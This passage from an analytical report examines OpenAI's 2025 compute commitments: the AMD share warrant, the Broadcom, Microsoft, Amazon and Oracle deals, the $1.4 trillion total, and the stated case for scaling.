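The warrant works as a discount that AMD pays in shares. In its filing, AMD calls the warrant a "material inducement" for OpenAI to buy, and the two companies agreed to treat it as a sales discount for tax purposes. OpenAI or a partner first pays for a gigawatt of chips. After AMD has delivered them and the other conditions are met, OpenAI gets a batch of AMD shares for almost nothing. It can sell those shares to help pay for the next gigawatt.

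All 160 million AMD shares in the warrant were worth about $34 billion on October 6, according to Finviz's *AMD pays a high price for blockbuster OpenAI deal*. The Economist's *Much of AI boom depends on one company* (2025) cited an estimate of about $90 billion for the chips. If OpenAI received the shares in six equal batches at the October 6 price, it would get $5.7 billion in stock for each gigawatt of chips, which would cost about $15 billion. At $600 a share, the warrant would be worth $96 billion, more than the estimated cost of the chips.

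The discount may be smaller than this suggests. *OpenAI-Broadcom agreement sends shares of chipmaker soaring* (Bass and Ghaffary, 2025) reports that chips for a gigawatt cost roughly $35 billion at the time. At that price, chips for 6 GW would cost $210 billion, and $34 billion of shares would cover 16% of that.

OpenAI can't use the warrant to pay for the first gigawatt of chips, because it receives the shares only after delivery. But purchases by approved third parties also count toward OpenAI's shares, so a cloud company could borrow the money, buy the chips and rent them to OpenAI, and OpenAI would still get the AMD stock.

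New shares issued under the warrant reduce the percentage of AMD that its other shareholders own. At first those shareholders still gained, because AMD's market value rose by more than $60 billion on the announcement, nearly twice the value of the entire warrant. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the deal "clever" but was surprised that AMD would give away 10% of itself before building the product, according to Newsio's *Nvidia’s Huang says he’s surprised AMD offered 10% of the company* (2025).

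In February 2026, AMD issued a similar one-cent warrant to Meta, which also made a binding commitment to buy 1 GW of chips, according to a filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. Meta is highly profitable and could afford the chips without AMD's shares, so AMD probably offered the warrants mainly to win large customers from Nvidia, although OpenAI needed the money more.

### Broadcom and the memory makers

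On October 13, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would design 10 GW of its own AI processors. Broadcom would help develop and deploy them and supply the networking equipment that connects them. Installation would start in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029. The companies already had agreements to develop and supply the chips, but for the finished racks they had signed only a term sheet, which outlines the main terms and usually comes before a contract.

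OpenAI and Broadcom published no price, and Broadcom did not offer an investment or shares. At $35 billion per gigawatt, 10 GW of chips would cost $350 billion. People familiar with the matter told Bass and Ghaffary that OpenAI planned to spend "tens of billions of dollars" on Broadcom's chips, which implies less than $10 billion per gigawatt. Custom chips can be cheaper, and saving money was a main reason OpenAI designed its own, but a gap this wide suggests that the estimate covered only part of the 10 GW.

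Processors also need memory chips to hold the data they are working on. On October 1, OpenAI (2025) announced partnerships with Samsung and SK hynix, which planned to expand production toward a monthly target of 900,000 wafers, the silicon disks from which manufacturers cut chips. Samsung described that number as the most OpenAI was projected to need. The agreements were only letters of intent, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s Stargate project taps Samsung, SK Hynix for chip supply* (2025).

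### The trillion-dollar tally

On October 7, the Financial Times calculated that OpenAI's deals with Nvidia, AMD, Oracle and CoreWeave would give it more than 20 GW over the next decade at a cost of about $1 trillion, based on the OpenAI executives' figure of $50 billion per gigawatt. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Computing Deals Top $1 Trillion* (2025) quotes the article's opening paragraphs, which describe the $50 billion as the cost "to deploy" a gigawatt. That sounds more like the price of building a site than of running one for years.

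Nvidia's 10 GW, AMD's 6 GW and Oracle's 4.5 GW add up to 20.5 GW, so the tally seems to treat all three as separate capacity. But the AMD and Oracle figures may overlap. The Economist reported that some analysts expected AMD to supply most of the chips for Oracle's OpenAI contract, and Oracle placed a major order with AMD the following week, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Deals With Broadcom, AMD Show How Big AI Market Can Be* (2025). If Oracle used AMD chips for all 4.5 GW, the tally would count $225 billion twice.

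The Broadcom announcement came too late to be included in the tally. Adding its 10 GW would bring the total to more than 30 GW and $1.5 trillion. But Broadcom's racks will go into OpenAI's own sites and its partners' data centers, so this addition could also count the same capacity twice.

DA Davidson analyst Gil Luria, who said OpenAI was in no position to make these commitments, estimated that the company could lose about $10 billion in 2025, PYMNTS reported. OpenAI had annual revenue of about $12 billion and had raised about $47 billion from investors in total, according to The Decoder. Spread over ten years, $1 trillion would cost OpenAI $100 billion a year, about eight times its annual revenue.

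Luria was right that OpenAI could not afford the total, but OpenAI had not committed to paying all of it. It could stop after buying 1 GW of AMD chips, and it had no final contract with Nvidia. His objection is much stronger for the Oracle contract, which OpenAI had signed.

### Altman's answer

An interviewer for Stratechery asked Altman that week who would pay for the deals. "I expect OpenAI revenue to pay for it," he replied in *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*. The interviewer pointed out that the suppliers would have to borrow in the meantime, and suggested that OpenAI's promise to buy would help them get better interest rates. Altman agreed and said OpenAI was working on ways to help with financing "ahead of revenue", but did not describe them. A promise to buy reassures lenders only if they think OpenAI can keep it, which Luria doubted.

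Brockman told Goldman that ten times as much compute might not bring in ten times as much revenue, but said, "I don't think we would be that far." OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 GW of compute and a revenue run rate of just over $20 billion, or about $10.5 billion per gigawatt. If it kept earning that much per gigawatt, its revenue would cover the $8.5 billion a year that Epoch AI estimates it costs to own and run one, but not the $13.3 billion a year that Oracle would charge on average. OpenAI also has to pay its staff. Even on Brockman's optimistic assumption, the plan works only if OpenAI gets much of its compute at close to cost. This gave it a good reason to want both AMD's discount and cheaper chips of its own.

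### Sora 2 and the age of the talks

Little new public evidence about AI capability appeared between the Nvidia announcement and the October deals, apart from Sora 2. OpenAI released this video model at the end of September with an app for making and sharing clips. The app topped Apple's App Store chart, and Altman treated its popularity as proof of demand, according to MEXC's *Sam Altman pulls Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, AMD, Broadcom, and SoftBank* (2025), which retells a Wall Street Journal report.

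Sora 2 increased OpenAI's need for chips because generating video takes a lot of computing and users made many videos. Altman told Stratechery that over 30% of active users were creating videos in the first few days. But he said that many were making memes for a few friends, that no advertising model could cover the cost of this, and that some users would have to pay for each video. The app was therefore better evidence of OpenAI's need for more compute than of its ability to recover the cost.

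The app's success also came too late to have started either set of talks. Altman said OpenAI had been working with Broadcom for 18 months, or since about April 2024. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, had hinted at the deal on an earnings call in September, and reports early that month described an order worth perhaps $10 billion.

The AMD deal followed years of discussions about chips for OpenAI, according to Wallstreetcn's *Without hiring investment banks or law firms, OpenAI "independently completed" a transaction* (2025), which summarizes a Financial Times report. By June, AMD was designing complete racks for lead customers that would "deploy a crazy high volume", an AMD executive told reporters, according to CRN's *How Two Big Decisions Helped AMD Win The OpenAI Deal*. OpenAI's leaders could have tested Sora 2 long before the public did, and its computing needs may have influenced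 the final amounts, but there is no published account of this.

### One plan, leverage over Nvidia or willing suppliers

The deals may have been parts of a single plan. OpenAI announced 26 GW of chips from three suppliers in less than a month, and all three were due to start deliveries by the second half of 2026, The Information noted. The memory agreements also suggest this, because OpenAI would have little reason to arrange memory on that scale unless it was planning its chip supply as a whole. When Stratechery asked how they fitted in, Altman said, "There is a plan," and promised to explain it within a few months. He also said OpenAI had been thinking about the buildup for a long time. Any such plan probably predated September, given how long the company had been talking to AMD and Broadcom. It is not publicly known when OpenAI settled on 6 GW and 10 GW.

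OpenAI may also have wanted leverage over Nvidia. It was still negotiating the final Nvidia contract, and a customer with other suppliers can push for lower prices. Renting Google's chips had already helped bring Huang back to negotiations in June. Investors seem to have seen AMD's gain as Nvidia's loss, since Nvidia's market value fell on October 6 by nearly as many dollars as AMD's rose. Altman said the AMD chips would come on top of OpenAI's purchases from Nvidia, which would keep growing, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI signs 6GW AMD GPU deal*, though OpenAI had reason to reassure a supplier it still depended on. Leverage explains OpenAI's choice of suppliers better than it explains the extra gigawatts, because OpenAI could have gained leverage by moving some of Nvidia's 10 GW to AMD without raising the total.

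Suppliers' eagerness better explains the AMD deal's timing and terms. In September, Oracle's market value had jumped by more than $250 billion when its OpenAI contract became public, and Broadcom's by almost $200 billion on reports of its chip order. Any chipmaker could see that a deal with OpenAI might raise its share price. Wallstreetcn writes that chip companies often made the first approach, and that Su "tried again" and asked what terms AMD and OpenAI could reach. AMD then offered a form of payment that would be worth more if AMD's shares rose. Altman called the jumps in partners' share prices "a little silly" and did not expect them to last.

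OpenAI was also deliberately relying on other companies' ability to borrow. In The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025), a senior executive described the strategy as "How does [OpenAI] leverage other people’s balance sheets?" Wallstreetcn reports that OpenAI's team dealt with the technical side first and left financial details for later, which suggests a different priority, but the AMD warrant was part of the deal from the day it was signed.

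On October 2, *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX* (Ghaffary, 2025) reported that current and former OpenAI employees had sold $6.6 billion of stock to buyers including SoftBank and MGX. The sale valued the company at $500 billion, up from $300 billion in the spring. The money went to the sellers, so it did not pay for any chips. The sale may have made partners more confident that OpenAI could raise its share of the funding, but it came too late to have started the talks with AMD.

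The Broadcom agreement was the larger of the two, and supplier financing does not explain it. OpenAI declined to tell Bass and Ghaffary how it would pay for the chips. It had wanted its own processors since at least early 2024, and the prospect of lower costs is enough to explain why. The agreement's size, 10 GW, is harder to explain, but a term sheet allowed OpenAI to announce it without first finding the money.

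## Late October and November 2025: Microsoft, Amazon and the $1.4 trillion total

Between October 28 and November 3, 2025, OpenAI replaced its corporate structure and announced cloud contracts worth $288 billion with Microsoft and Amazon. These deals nearly doubled the known value of the contracts it had signed that year, from about $322 billion to about $610 billion. On October 28, Altman put OpenAI's total commitments at about $1.4 trillion. Signed contracts make up less than half of that total, and much of the rest came from the chip deals of September and October.

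### The recapitalization

OpenAI's recapitalization turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public mission alongside shareholder profits, and gave investors ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and began with 26% of the shares. In a joint statement with Microsoft, OpenAI (2025) valued Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion, or roughly 27%. Those figures imply that the whole company was worth $500 billion, the same as in the employee stock sale at the start of the month.

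OpenAI had to finish its recapitalization by the end of the year or soon after to receive $20 billion of the SoftBank funding round. It first needed an agreement with Microsoft, and the talks took months, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Get 27% of OpenAI, Access to AI Models Until 2032*. The two companies disagreed about what would happen once OpenAI achieved AGI. Under the new terms, an independent panel must verify any claim that OpenAI has achieved AGI, and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue ends if the panel confirms it.

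Storyboard18's *Sam Altman unveils $1.4 trillion AI expansion plan* (2025) linked the total to the restructuring, which removed limits on OpenAI's ability to raise outside capital. The restructuring came after the Oracle, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom deals, so it could not have directly triggered them. But OpenAI's leaders had been planning for it since at least March and may have been more willing to sign large deals because they expected to be able to sell shares.

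### Whether OpenAI needed $250 billion of Azure

In the same agreement, OpenAI contracted to buy an additional $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. The companies announced both terms in a single sentence. Thurrott wrote that Microsoft gave up the right "in return" for the purchase. Fortune (2025) also presented the purchase as a counterpart to Microsoft's concession on cloud exclusivity. Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), the law firm that advised OpenAI, described the purchase as part of the transaction.

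Something similar had happened in January, when Microsoft announced a large new Azure commitment by OpenAI together with the change from exclusivity to a right of first refusal. So twice in ten months, Microsoft gave up some control over where OpenAI bought computing, while OpenAI promised to buy more from Microsoft.

The way OpenAI and Microsoft announced the October purchase also suggests bargaining. They gave a round number of dollars, but no gigawatts, sites or end date. OpenAI had announced its deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom in gigawatts, and it had given the capacity of the Oracle deal before the price became public. If OpenAI had started from an estimate of the chips it needed, one might expect it to mention the capacity. But it may have made such an estimate and kept it private.

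Still, OpenAI could plausibly use this much computing power. Oracle's contract averages $13.3 billion a year per gigawatt. At that price, $250 billion would pay for about 2.7 GW for seven years, if the contract lasts that long. OpenAI had 1.9 GW in total at the end of 2025, after tripling its capacity in each of the previous two years. It paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, according to Where's Your Ed At. Spending $250 billion over seven years would average about $36 billion a year, which is a large increase but a modest one by OpenAI's standards.

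If OpenAI would have bought the same amount of computing anyway, agreeing to buy it from Microsoft cost much less than $250 billion. The added cost would be any premium Azure charged over other suppliers, plus the risk of paying for capacity OpenAI didn't need. If Azure were 10% more expensive, a purely hypothetical figure, OpenAI would have given up about $25 billion for Microsoft's concessions. That could be a good bargain for a company that had $20 billion of funding at stake and strongly wanted to choose its own suppliers.

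OpenAI's need for computing therefore explains why it could accept the Azure purchase, while Microsoft's bargaining position better explains the date and the choice of supplier, and probably influenced the size too. The purchase was part of a larger package in which Microsoft also extended its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, and gained the freedom to pursue AGI on its own. The published terms don't show how much of the $250 billion was in exchange for Microsoft's support of the recapitalization and how much was for the end of its right of first refusal.

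The deal can be explained without any new evidence about AI capability. OpenAI's leaders would hardly have made such an expensive commitment unless they expected demand to grow, but they already expected that when they signed the Oracle contract in June.

### Amazon's $38 billion

On November 3, six days after Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, OpenAI (2025) announced a seven-year, $38 billion agreement with Amazon Web Services. The agreement averages $5.4 billion a year, which would pay for about 0.4 GW at Oracle's average price, so the deal was small by that autumn's standards.

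OpenAI could start using Amazon's computing immediately. Amazon would provide hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips and aimed to have all the planned capacity running before the end of 2026. Most of OpenAI's other large deals would start providing computing later. Oracle's big contract was due to begin in 2027, and the first chips under the Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom plans were due in the second half of 2026. A shortage of computing therefore explains the Amazon deal better than it explains those deals.

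The shortage had lasted all year, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI signed in November. Axios' *OpenAI, Amazon strike 7-year, $38 billion deal* (2025) pointed to the new terms with Microsoft, which let OpenAI buy elsewhere without first offering Microsoft the business. The Amazon deal came six days later, which is very little time to negotiate a contract this large, so the two companies had presumably begun talking while Microsoft still had its right of first refusal. Under the old terms, OpenAI could still have gone to Amazon if Microsoft had declined the work, and OpenAI had already used other suppliers that way. Microsoft's concession removed a step and probably determined when the companies could announce the deal.

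Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Axios saw the new OpenAI contract as part of an effort to get major AI companies to depend on Amazon's data centers.

### The total on October 28

During a livestream about the restructuring, Altman said OpenAI's commitments came to about 30 GW, with a total cost of ownership of roughly $1.4 trillion "over the years". That sum included the deals already announced with AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia, Oracle and others, according to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Wants To Get To $1 Trillion a Year in Infrastructure Spend*. Altman was mostly adding up earlier steps, so no single event in late October explains the total.

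The four suppliers that Axios named can account for the whole 30 GW. Nvidia and Broadcom had each announced 10 GW, AMD 6 GW and Oracle 4.5 GW, for a total of 30.5 GW. Three weeks earlier, before the Broadcom announcement, the Financial Times had counted just over 20 GW and about $1 trillion. Broadcom's 10 GW could therefore explain most of the difference between $1 trillion and $1.4 trillion.

At 30 GW, Altman's figure comes to about $47 billion per gigawatt. He seems to have had about five years of use in mind, because he described a future cost target using a "five-year lifecycle", according to Briefly's *5 interesting quotes from Sam Altman's livestream*. That works out to about $9.3 billion per gigawatt a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion for owning and running one. OpenAI may have reached $1.4 trillion by multiplying its gigawatts by a standard cost, as the Financial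 Times did, rather than by adding up its agreed payments to each supplier.

Altman left his most ambitious plan out of the total. He still wanted to be able to build a gigawatt every week, and added that he hoped to cut the cost to about $20 billion per gigawatt. At that pace and cost, OpenAI would spend about $1 trillion a year. He said OpenAI was "not committed to this yet".

### The backstop dispute

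Altman repeated the $1.4 trillion figure nine days later, while trying to end an argument about whether taxpayers might have to support OpenAI's spending. On November 5, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that she hoped to finance advanced chips with help from banks and private equity, and with a government "backstop" or guarantee. According to a CNN report carried by KTVZ, she said the guarantee could "really drop the cost of the financing" and increase the loan-to-value, the share of a purchase that lenders will cover.

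A guarantee has this effect because the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower can't. To use invented percentages, suppose a company wants to buy $35 billion of chips and lenders will cover 60% of the price. The company must find the other $14 billion elsewhere. If a guarantee persuades lenders to cover 80%, it needs only $7 billion. Taxpayers would take on part of the risk that AI companies earn too little to repay their loans.

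The interviewer asked Friar whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, and she answered, "Exactly," according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter to Altman (2026). Friar withdrew the remark that evening. She said in a LinkedIn post that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" and that OpenAI was not seeking one for its infrastructure commitments (quoted in Slashdot, *OpenAI CFO Says Company Isn't Seeking Government Backstop, Clarifying Prior Comment*).

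On November 6, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a federal bailout for AI. Altman posted a long reply to the controversy a few hours later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* (2025). He wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers. According to CIOL (2025), he argued that if the company failed, the market should deal with it. He made an exception for chip factories in the United States, for which OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees. He also suggested that governments could build and own data centers for their own purposes.

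Altman's denial did not rule out all government support. On October 27, the day before the recapitalization, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI servers and data centers. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the credit would be worth $17.5 billion per gigawatt if the whole cost qualified. OpenAI also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of the electrical equipment that data centers need. Warren pointed out that Altman had rejected guarantees for OpenAI's own data centers but not support for the industry, which would also benefit OpenAI.

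These requests differ from a guarantee for OpenAI's debts. A tax credit lowers the cost of building, and the government pays it even if the project succeeds, while a guarantee costs the government money mainly when a borrower fails. But Friar's remark is hard to dismiss as just a poor choice of words, because it was close to what OpenAI had proposed in September, when it asked for wider loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips.

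In an interview released the same week, Altman had also predicted that the government would end up as the "insurer of last resort" because AI would be so important to the economy, Common Dreams reported. In his November 6 post, he limited this role to catastrophes such as a national AI-driven cyberattack and said it did not apply to a company that had made bad investments.

The dispute supports the view that OpenAI's plans depended on money it had not yet found. According to a Financial Times breakdown that Fortune (2025) reproduced, SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave had already borrowed $30 billion to build for OpenAI, and Blue Owl Capital and Crusoe had taken on $28 billion in loans. HSBC estimated that OpenAI would need another $207 billion even if it was earning more than $200 billion a year by 2030. As Friar argued, cheaper loans would have helped both OpenAI and its partners.

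### Five years or eight

In the November 6 post, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next 8 years", according to ITPro. This was less firm than his October statement that OpenAI had already committed to the 30 GW. It was more specific about timing, since in October he had spoken only of the cost "over the years".

Three days before the post, Axios had reported that OpenAI would spend more than $1.4 trillion over five years. That would average $280 billion a year, compared with $175 billion a year over eight years. Axios may have taken the five years from the working life of the equipment. OpenAI plans to install the chips over several years, so the last would still be in use long after the first had worn out, and the payments would continue well beyond five years.

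The CoreWeave contracts end around 2030, the Amazon contract runs until 2032, and Broadcom is due to finish installing its racks at the end of 2029. If the last racks run for four or five years, eight years is a reasonable period for most of the spending. Altman also had an obvious interest in choosing the longer period, because he was answering critics who thought the bill was too high.

### Taking the $1.4 trillion apart

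Altman did not publish a breakdown by supplier. In early November, one investor combined announced contracts with estimates and got a total of about $1.15 trillion.

| Supplier | Tally ($ billion) | Source of the number | What OpenAI had agreed by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | 350 | Estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt for 10 GW | Term sheet for finished racks |
| Oracle | 300 | Press reports; OpenAI confirmed more than $300 billion | Signed contract |
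| Microsoft | 250 | Announcement by both companies | Signed contract |
| Nvidia | 100 | Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI | Letter of intent |
| AMD | 90 | Estimate for 6 GW | Binding purchase of 1 GW |
| Amazon | 38 | Announcement by both companies | Signed contract |
| CoreWeave | 22.4 | CoreWeave's announcements, as a maximum | Signed contracts |

The four cloud suppliers account for $610 billion. The other $540 billion, for the three chip suppliers, is much less certain. The Nvidia figure doesn't belong in a list of OpenAI's spending, because Nvidia planned to pay that money to OpenAI. The tally cites the companies' announcement as the source of the $90 billion for AMD, but AMD had said only that it expected "tens of billions of dollars" in revenue.

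OpenAI's own accounts are a stronger source. In March 2026 they showed $665 billion of purchase commitments, most of it for compute according to The Next Web. That is fairly close to the $610 billion for the cloud contracts, although OpenAI had signed further deals and made some payments in the meantime. AIStockWire's count of signed OpenAI contracts had reached $730.4 billion by November 2026. Oracle and Microsoft account for $550 billion of that, which leaves $180 billion for all other suppliers, too little to include a $350 billion Broadcom contract.

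The tally's figures for Nvidia and AMD may also be too low. At $35 billion per gigawatt, the price the investor used for Broadcom's chips, Nvidia's 10 GW would cost $350 billion and AMD's 6 GW would cost $210 billion, raising the total to about $1.5 trillion. Almost all of the difference between that total and the $610 billion of cloud contracts is for chips that OpenAI had not yet firmly agreed to buy.

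OpenAI may never need some of the planned capacity. Fortune (2025) reported that the company was spending almost $100 billion on backup data center capacity, in case new products or research created more demand than it expected. If the $1.4 trillion includes this spending, about 7% of the total is for backup capacity.

### How the same chip can count twice

The tally may count some chips twice, once under their supplier and once in the price of a cloud contract. If AMD supplied all the chips for Oracle's 4.5 GW, for example, the overlap would be $67.5 billion at the tally's price of $15 billion per gigawatt.

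The known overlap between those two companies is much smaller. Oracle planned to install 50,000 AMD chips starting in the third quarter of 2026 and to expand in 2027, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI’s New AI Hardware Deals Lift Suppliers*. OpenAI estimated in July that a little over 5 GW could run more than two million chips. At that rate, 50,000 chips would need about 0.1 GW, or somewhat more if the new chips use more power. It is unclear whether Oracle bought them for OpenAI.

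Under the Amazon contract, Amazon's data centers will run Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips for OpenAI. These chips are probably separate from Nvidia's planned 10 GW, which starts with a later generation, Vera Rubin. If Amazon or Microsoft later installs Vera Rubin chips for OpenAI, those chips could count toward both a cloud contract and the Nvidia plan.

Altman's total may also include double counting. The chip suppliers' plans add up to 26 GW, and adding Oracle's 4.5 GW brings the total to 30.5 GW only if Oracle's data centers use other chips. If they use chips already counted in the 26 GW, the total is 26 GW, or about $1.2 trillion at Altman's average cost per gigawatt.

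It is also unclear how the $250 billion for Azure fits into the $1.4 trillion. The four large deals already account for the 30 GW, so OpenAI may have left Azure out, or it may have assumed that Microsoft would house some of the chips already counted. Leaving out Amazon's $38 billion would make little difference, since it is less than 3% of the total and Altman was rounding.

HSBC added the Microsoft and Amazon contracts to its own model and arrived at a total of 36 GW, with contracts worth up to $1.8 trillion. It expected OpenAI to pay about $1.4 trillion of rent by 2033, the end of the eight-year period Altman had given. Altman's figure may have covered only what OpenAI would pay within those eight years, with further payments due on some contracts afterward, though the match could be a coincidence.

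### The comparison with January

| | January 2025 plan | October and November 2025 total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $500 billion | About $1.4 trillion | 2.8 times |
| Capacity | 10 GW, stated later | About 30 GW | 3 times |
| Cost per gigawatt | $50 billion | About $47 billion | 7% lower |
| Period | 4 years | 8 years | 2 times |
| Average per year | $125 billion | $175 billion | 1.4 times |
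| Whose figure | A joint company with several investors | OpenAI | |

The total rose because OpenAI planned to use more gigawatts. The cost per gigawatt fell only slightly, by $3 billion, but any fall is surprising because the later figure was supposed to include electricity and other running costs, whereas the January plan was an investment in data centers. OpenAI may have expected cheaper equipment, especially from its own chip designs. It may also have switched from measuring server power to measuring total site power, which costs less per gigawatt. The difference is too small to support either explanation.

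The longer period accounts for much of the increase in dollars. At its original pace, the January plan would have cost $1 trillion over eight years. The other $400 billion came from a faster pace. The average rose from 2.5 to 3.75 gigawatts a year, an increase of 50%.

Most of the payments would come in the later years, which these averages don't show. The investor who compiled the tally also guessed at a yearly schedule, in which OpenAI's payments to the seven suppliers grow from $6 billion in 2025 to $112 billion in 2028 and $295 billion in 2030. The 2025 figure looks too low, since OpenAI paid Microsoft alone $17.2 billion that year, although much of that may have come under older agreements. On this schedule, OpenAI would pay only $182 billion by the end of 2028, about when the January plan was due to end. The suppliers would have to spend much more than that by then, because they build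 the data centers before OpenAI pays to use them. Even so, most of the money OpenAI added to its plans in 2025 was for years that the January plan did not cover.

The change in who made the commitment may matter more than any of these ratios. In January, a joint company made the $500 billion commitment, with SoftBank responsible for the financing. The $1.4 trillion was Altman's figure for OpenAI alone. OpenAI's own commitment had grown from a planned initial contribution of less than $20 billion to about $610 billion in signed contracts, nearly half of it with Microsoft and Amazon.

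## What OpenAI's leaders said justified the pace

On October 8, 2025, two days after OpenAI announced its AMD deal, the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked Altman whether he would build on this scale if today's models were all OpenAI would ever have. "No, definitely not," Altman said in a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*. He said OpenAI would still expand because it saw demand it couldn't serve, but "we would not be going this aggressive if all we had was today's model". He added that OpenAI sees models "a year or two in advance".

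Altman attributed some expansion to current demand and the pace to future models. This is the closest any OpenAI leader has come in public to naming a trigger.

### The reasons in order

Altman had made the general case in *Three Observations* in February, before OpenAI signed any of its large contracts. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that economic value grows at a "super-exponential" rate with each further step in intelligence. He therefore saw no reason for exponentially rising investment to stop soon.

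In September, the week of the Nvidia announcement, Altman wrote that amazing things would be possible "if AI stays on the trajectory that we think it will". He wrote that with 10 GW of compute, AI might work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on earth, and that a shortage of compute would force people to choose between them. He also called more compute "the literal key to increasing revenue".

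The same week as the a16z interview, he told Stratechery that OpenAI was making "the company scale bet that this is the right time to do it". He said the bets were so big because he had never been more optimistic about research. He added that "we will find out" whether the decision was right.

Brockman put more weight on demand. In a podcast that OpenAI (2025) released with the Broadcom announcement on October 13, he called 10 GW "a drop in the bucket". OpenAI lacked the compute to offer Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that works for users overnight, to anyone but Pro subscribers.

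On October 29, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was comfortable with 30 GW and $1.4 trillion "given what we see on the horizon for model capability growth and revenue growth". In the same post, he said OpenAI's goal was to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He wrote that building a gigawatt every week would take more confidence in future models and revenue, as well as new technology and new kinds of financing.

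Two days later, Gerstner's podcast, BG2, released his exchange with Altman about OpenAI's reported $13 billion of revenue. Altman said the true figure was "well more" and offered to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares (Fortune, 2025). He then said OpenAI was taking "a forward bet" that ChatGPT would keep growing and that its cloud, consumer devices and AI for science would become valuable (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*).

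In a November 6 post, Altman said OpenAI was not expanding more gradually because large projects take years to build and because the company's risk of having too little computing power was "more significant and more likely than the risk of having too much", as CIOL quoted him.

Together, these statements form an argument with four premises: models will improve along a path OpenAI can foresee, better models will earn far more money, OpenAI has to order compute years before it needs it, and running short would hurt the company more than buying too much.

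### Can OpenAI foresee better models?

OpenAI's leaders had good reason to expect progress to continue. Brockman said in the Broadcom podcast that the company had little interest in compute at first but changed its mind around 2017, when it was training AI to play the video game Dota 2. Doubling the scale made the AI player about twice as good. In the eight years since, more compute had kept producing better models.

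In October 2025, OpenAI's leaders could see "a year or two" ahead, which meant October 2027 at the latest. The Oracle contract was not due to start until 2027, and Altman spread the $1.4 trillion over eight years. OpenAI was therefore relying on the trend to justify committing most of the money to years when it would be running models that nobody had seen.

Altman's account also suggests that OpenAI was better at predicting the direction of progress than where it would come from. He told a16z that after OpenAI discovered the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computation, he thought the company would probably never get that lucky again. He thought the same after reasoning models came along. He was also cautious about the next model. Nine days after the a16z interview, he said in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future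 of Intelligence* (2025) that there was "a chance" GPT-6 would do real science, of which GPT-5 had shown only glimmers.

*Three Observations* describes intelligence as rising with the logarithm of resources. If so, progress is predictable but expensive, because each equal improvement takes ten times the resources. Going from the 1.9 GW that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 to 30 GW is a 16-fold increase, or about 1.2 tenfold steps. Better chips and methods would add to the improvement from hardware alone. Whether that improvement is worth $1.4 trillion depends on what people will pay for it.

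The first part of the forecast has held up. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (July 2026), Friar wrote that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped optimize the software that runs OpenAI's models, which cut the cost of serving customers by 20%.

### Do better models earn more?

OpenAI's main evidence is that its revenue has grown in step with its compute. Friar published the figures in January 2026, and CalcSnippets' *OpenAI’s Business Flywheel Data Might Be the Most Brutal Argument Yet* reproduces them.

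| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (GW) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Annualized revenue ($ billion) | 2 | 6 | More than 20 |
| Revenue per gigawatt ($ billion) | 10 | 10 | About 10.5 |

The close match between compute and revenue doesn't prove that compute produced the revenue. A company with more revenue can also afford more compute and raise more money from investors to pay for it.

The bottom row also fits poorly with the claim that better models earn far more. OpenAI's models improved enormously between 2023 and 2025, yet each gigawatt brought in about the same revenue. Falling prices probably explain much of this. OpenAI may also have moved more of its capacity to research, which earns nothing immediately. Better models do seem to have attracted enough use to keep almost ten times as much compute busy without lowering the revenue from each gigawatt.

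That would be enough for Altman's plan. At $10.5 billion per gigawatt, 30 GW would bring in about $315 billion a year, which fits his prediction of hundreds of billions in revenue by 2030, reported by Malay Mail (2025). It also makes sense of what he told Horowitz, because with today's models OpenAI would presumably run out of paying uses long before it filled 16 times its current capacity.

Altman's nearer-term revenue forecasts were bold but not absurd. When Gerstner suggested that revenue might pass $100 billion in 2028 or 2029, Altman interjected, "How about '27?" Going from $20 billion to $100 billion in two years requires revenue to grow about 2.2 times each year, and OpenAI's had just tripled two years running. Ma reported that Microsoft's Nadella, also on the podcast, said OpenAI had beaten every business plan he had seen from it. But according to studioalpha's *The Question Hiding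 Underneath ChatGPT’s Scale*, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that ChatGPT had missed OpenAI's internal revenue target for 2025 and its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of that year.

The later revenue was more speculative. OpenAI had not yet released the devices or robots on Altman's list. Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen, host of *Conversations with Tyler*, that he was certain ChatGPT was not the best way for OpenAI to make money. He wanted to "discover new science and figure out a way to monetize that", so OpenAI did not yet have a business model for what he expected to be its biggest earner. He also expected profit margins to fall sharply on most goods and services, so AI could create as much value as *Three Observations* predicts without OpenAI collecting much of it.

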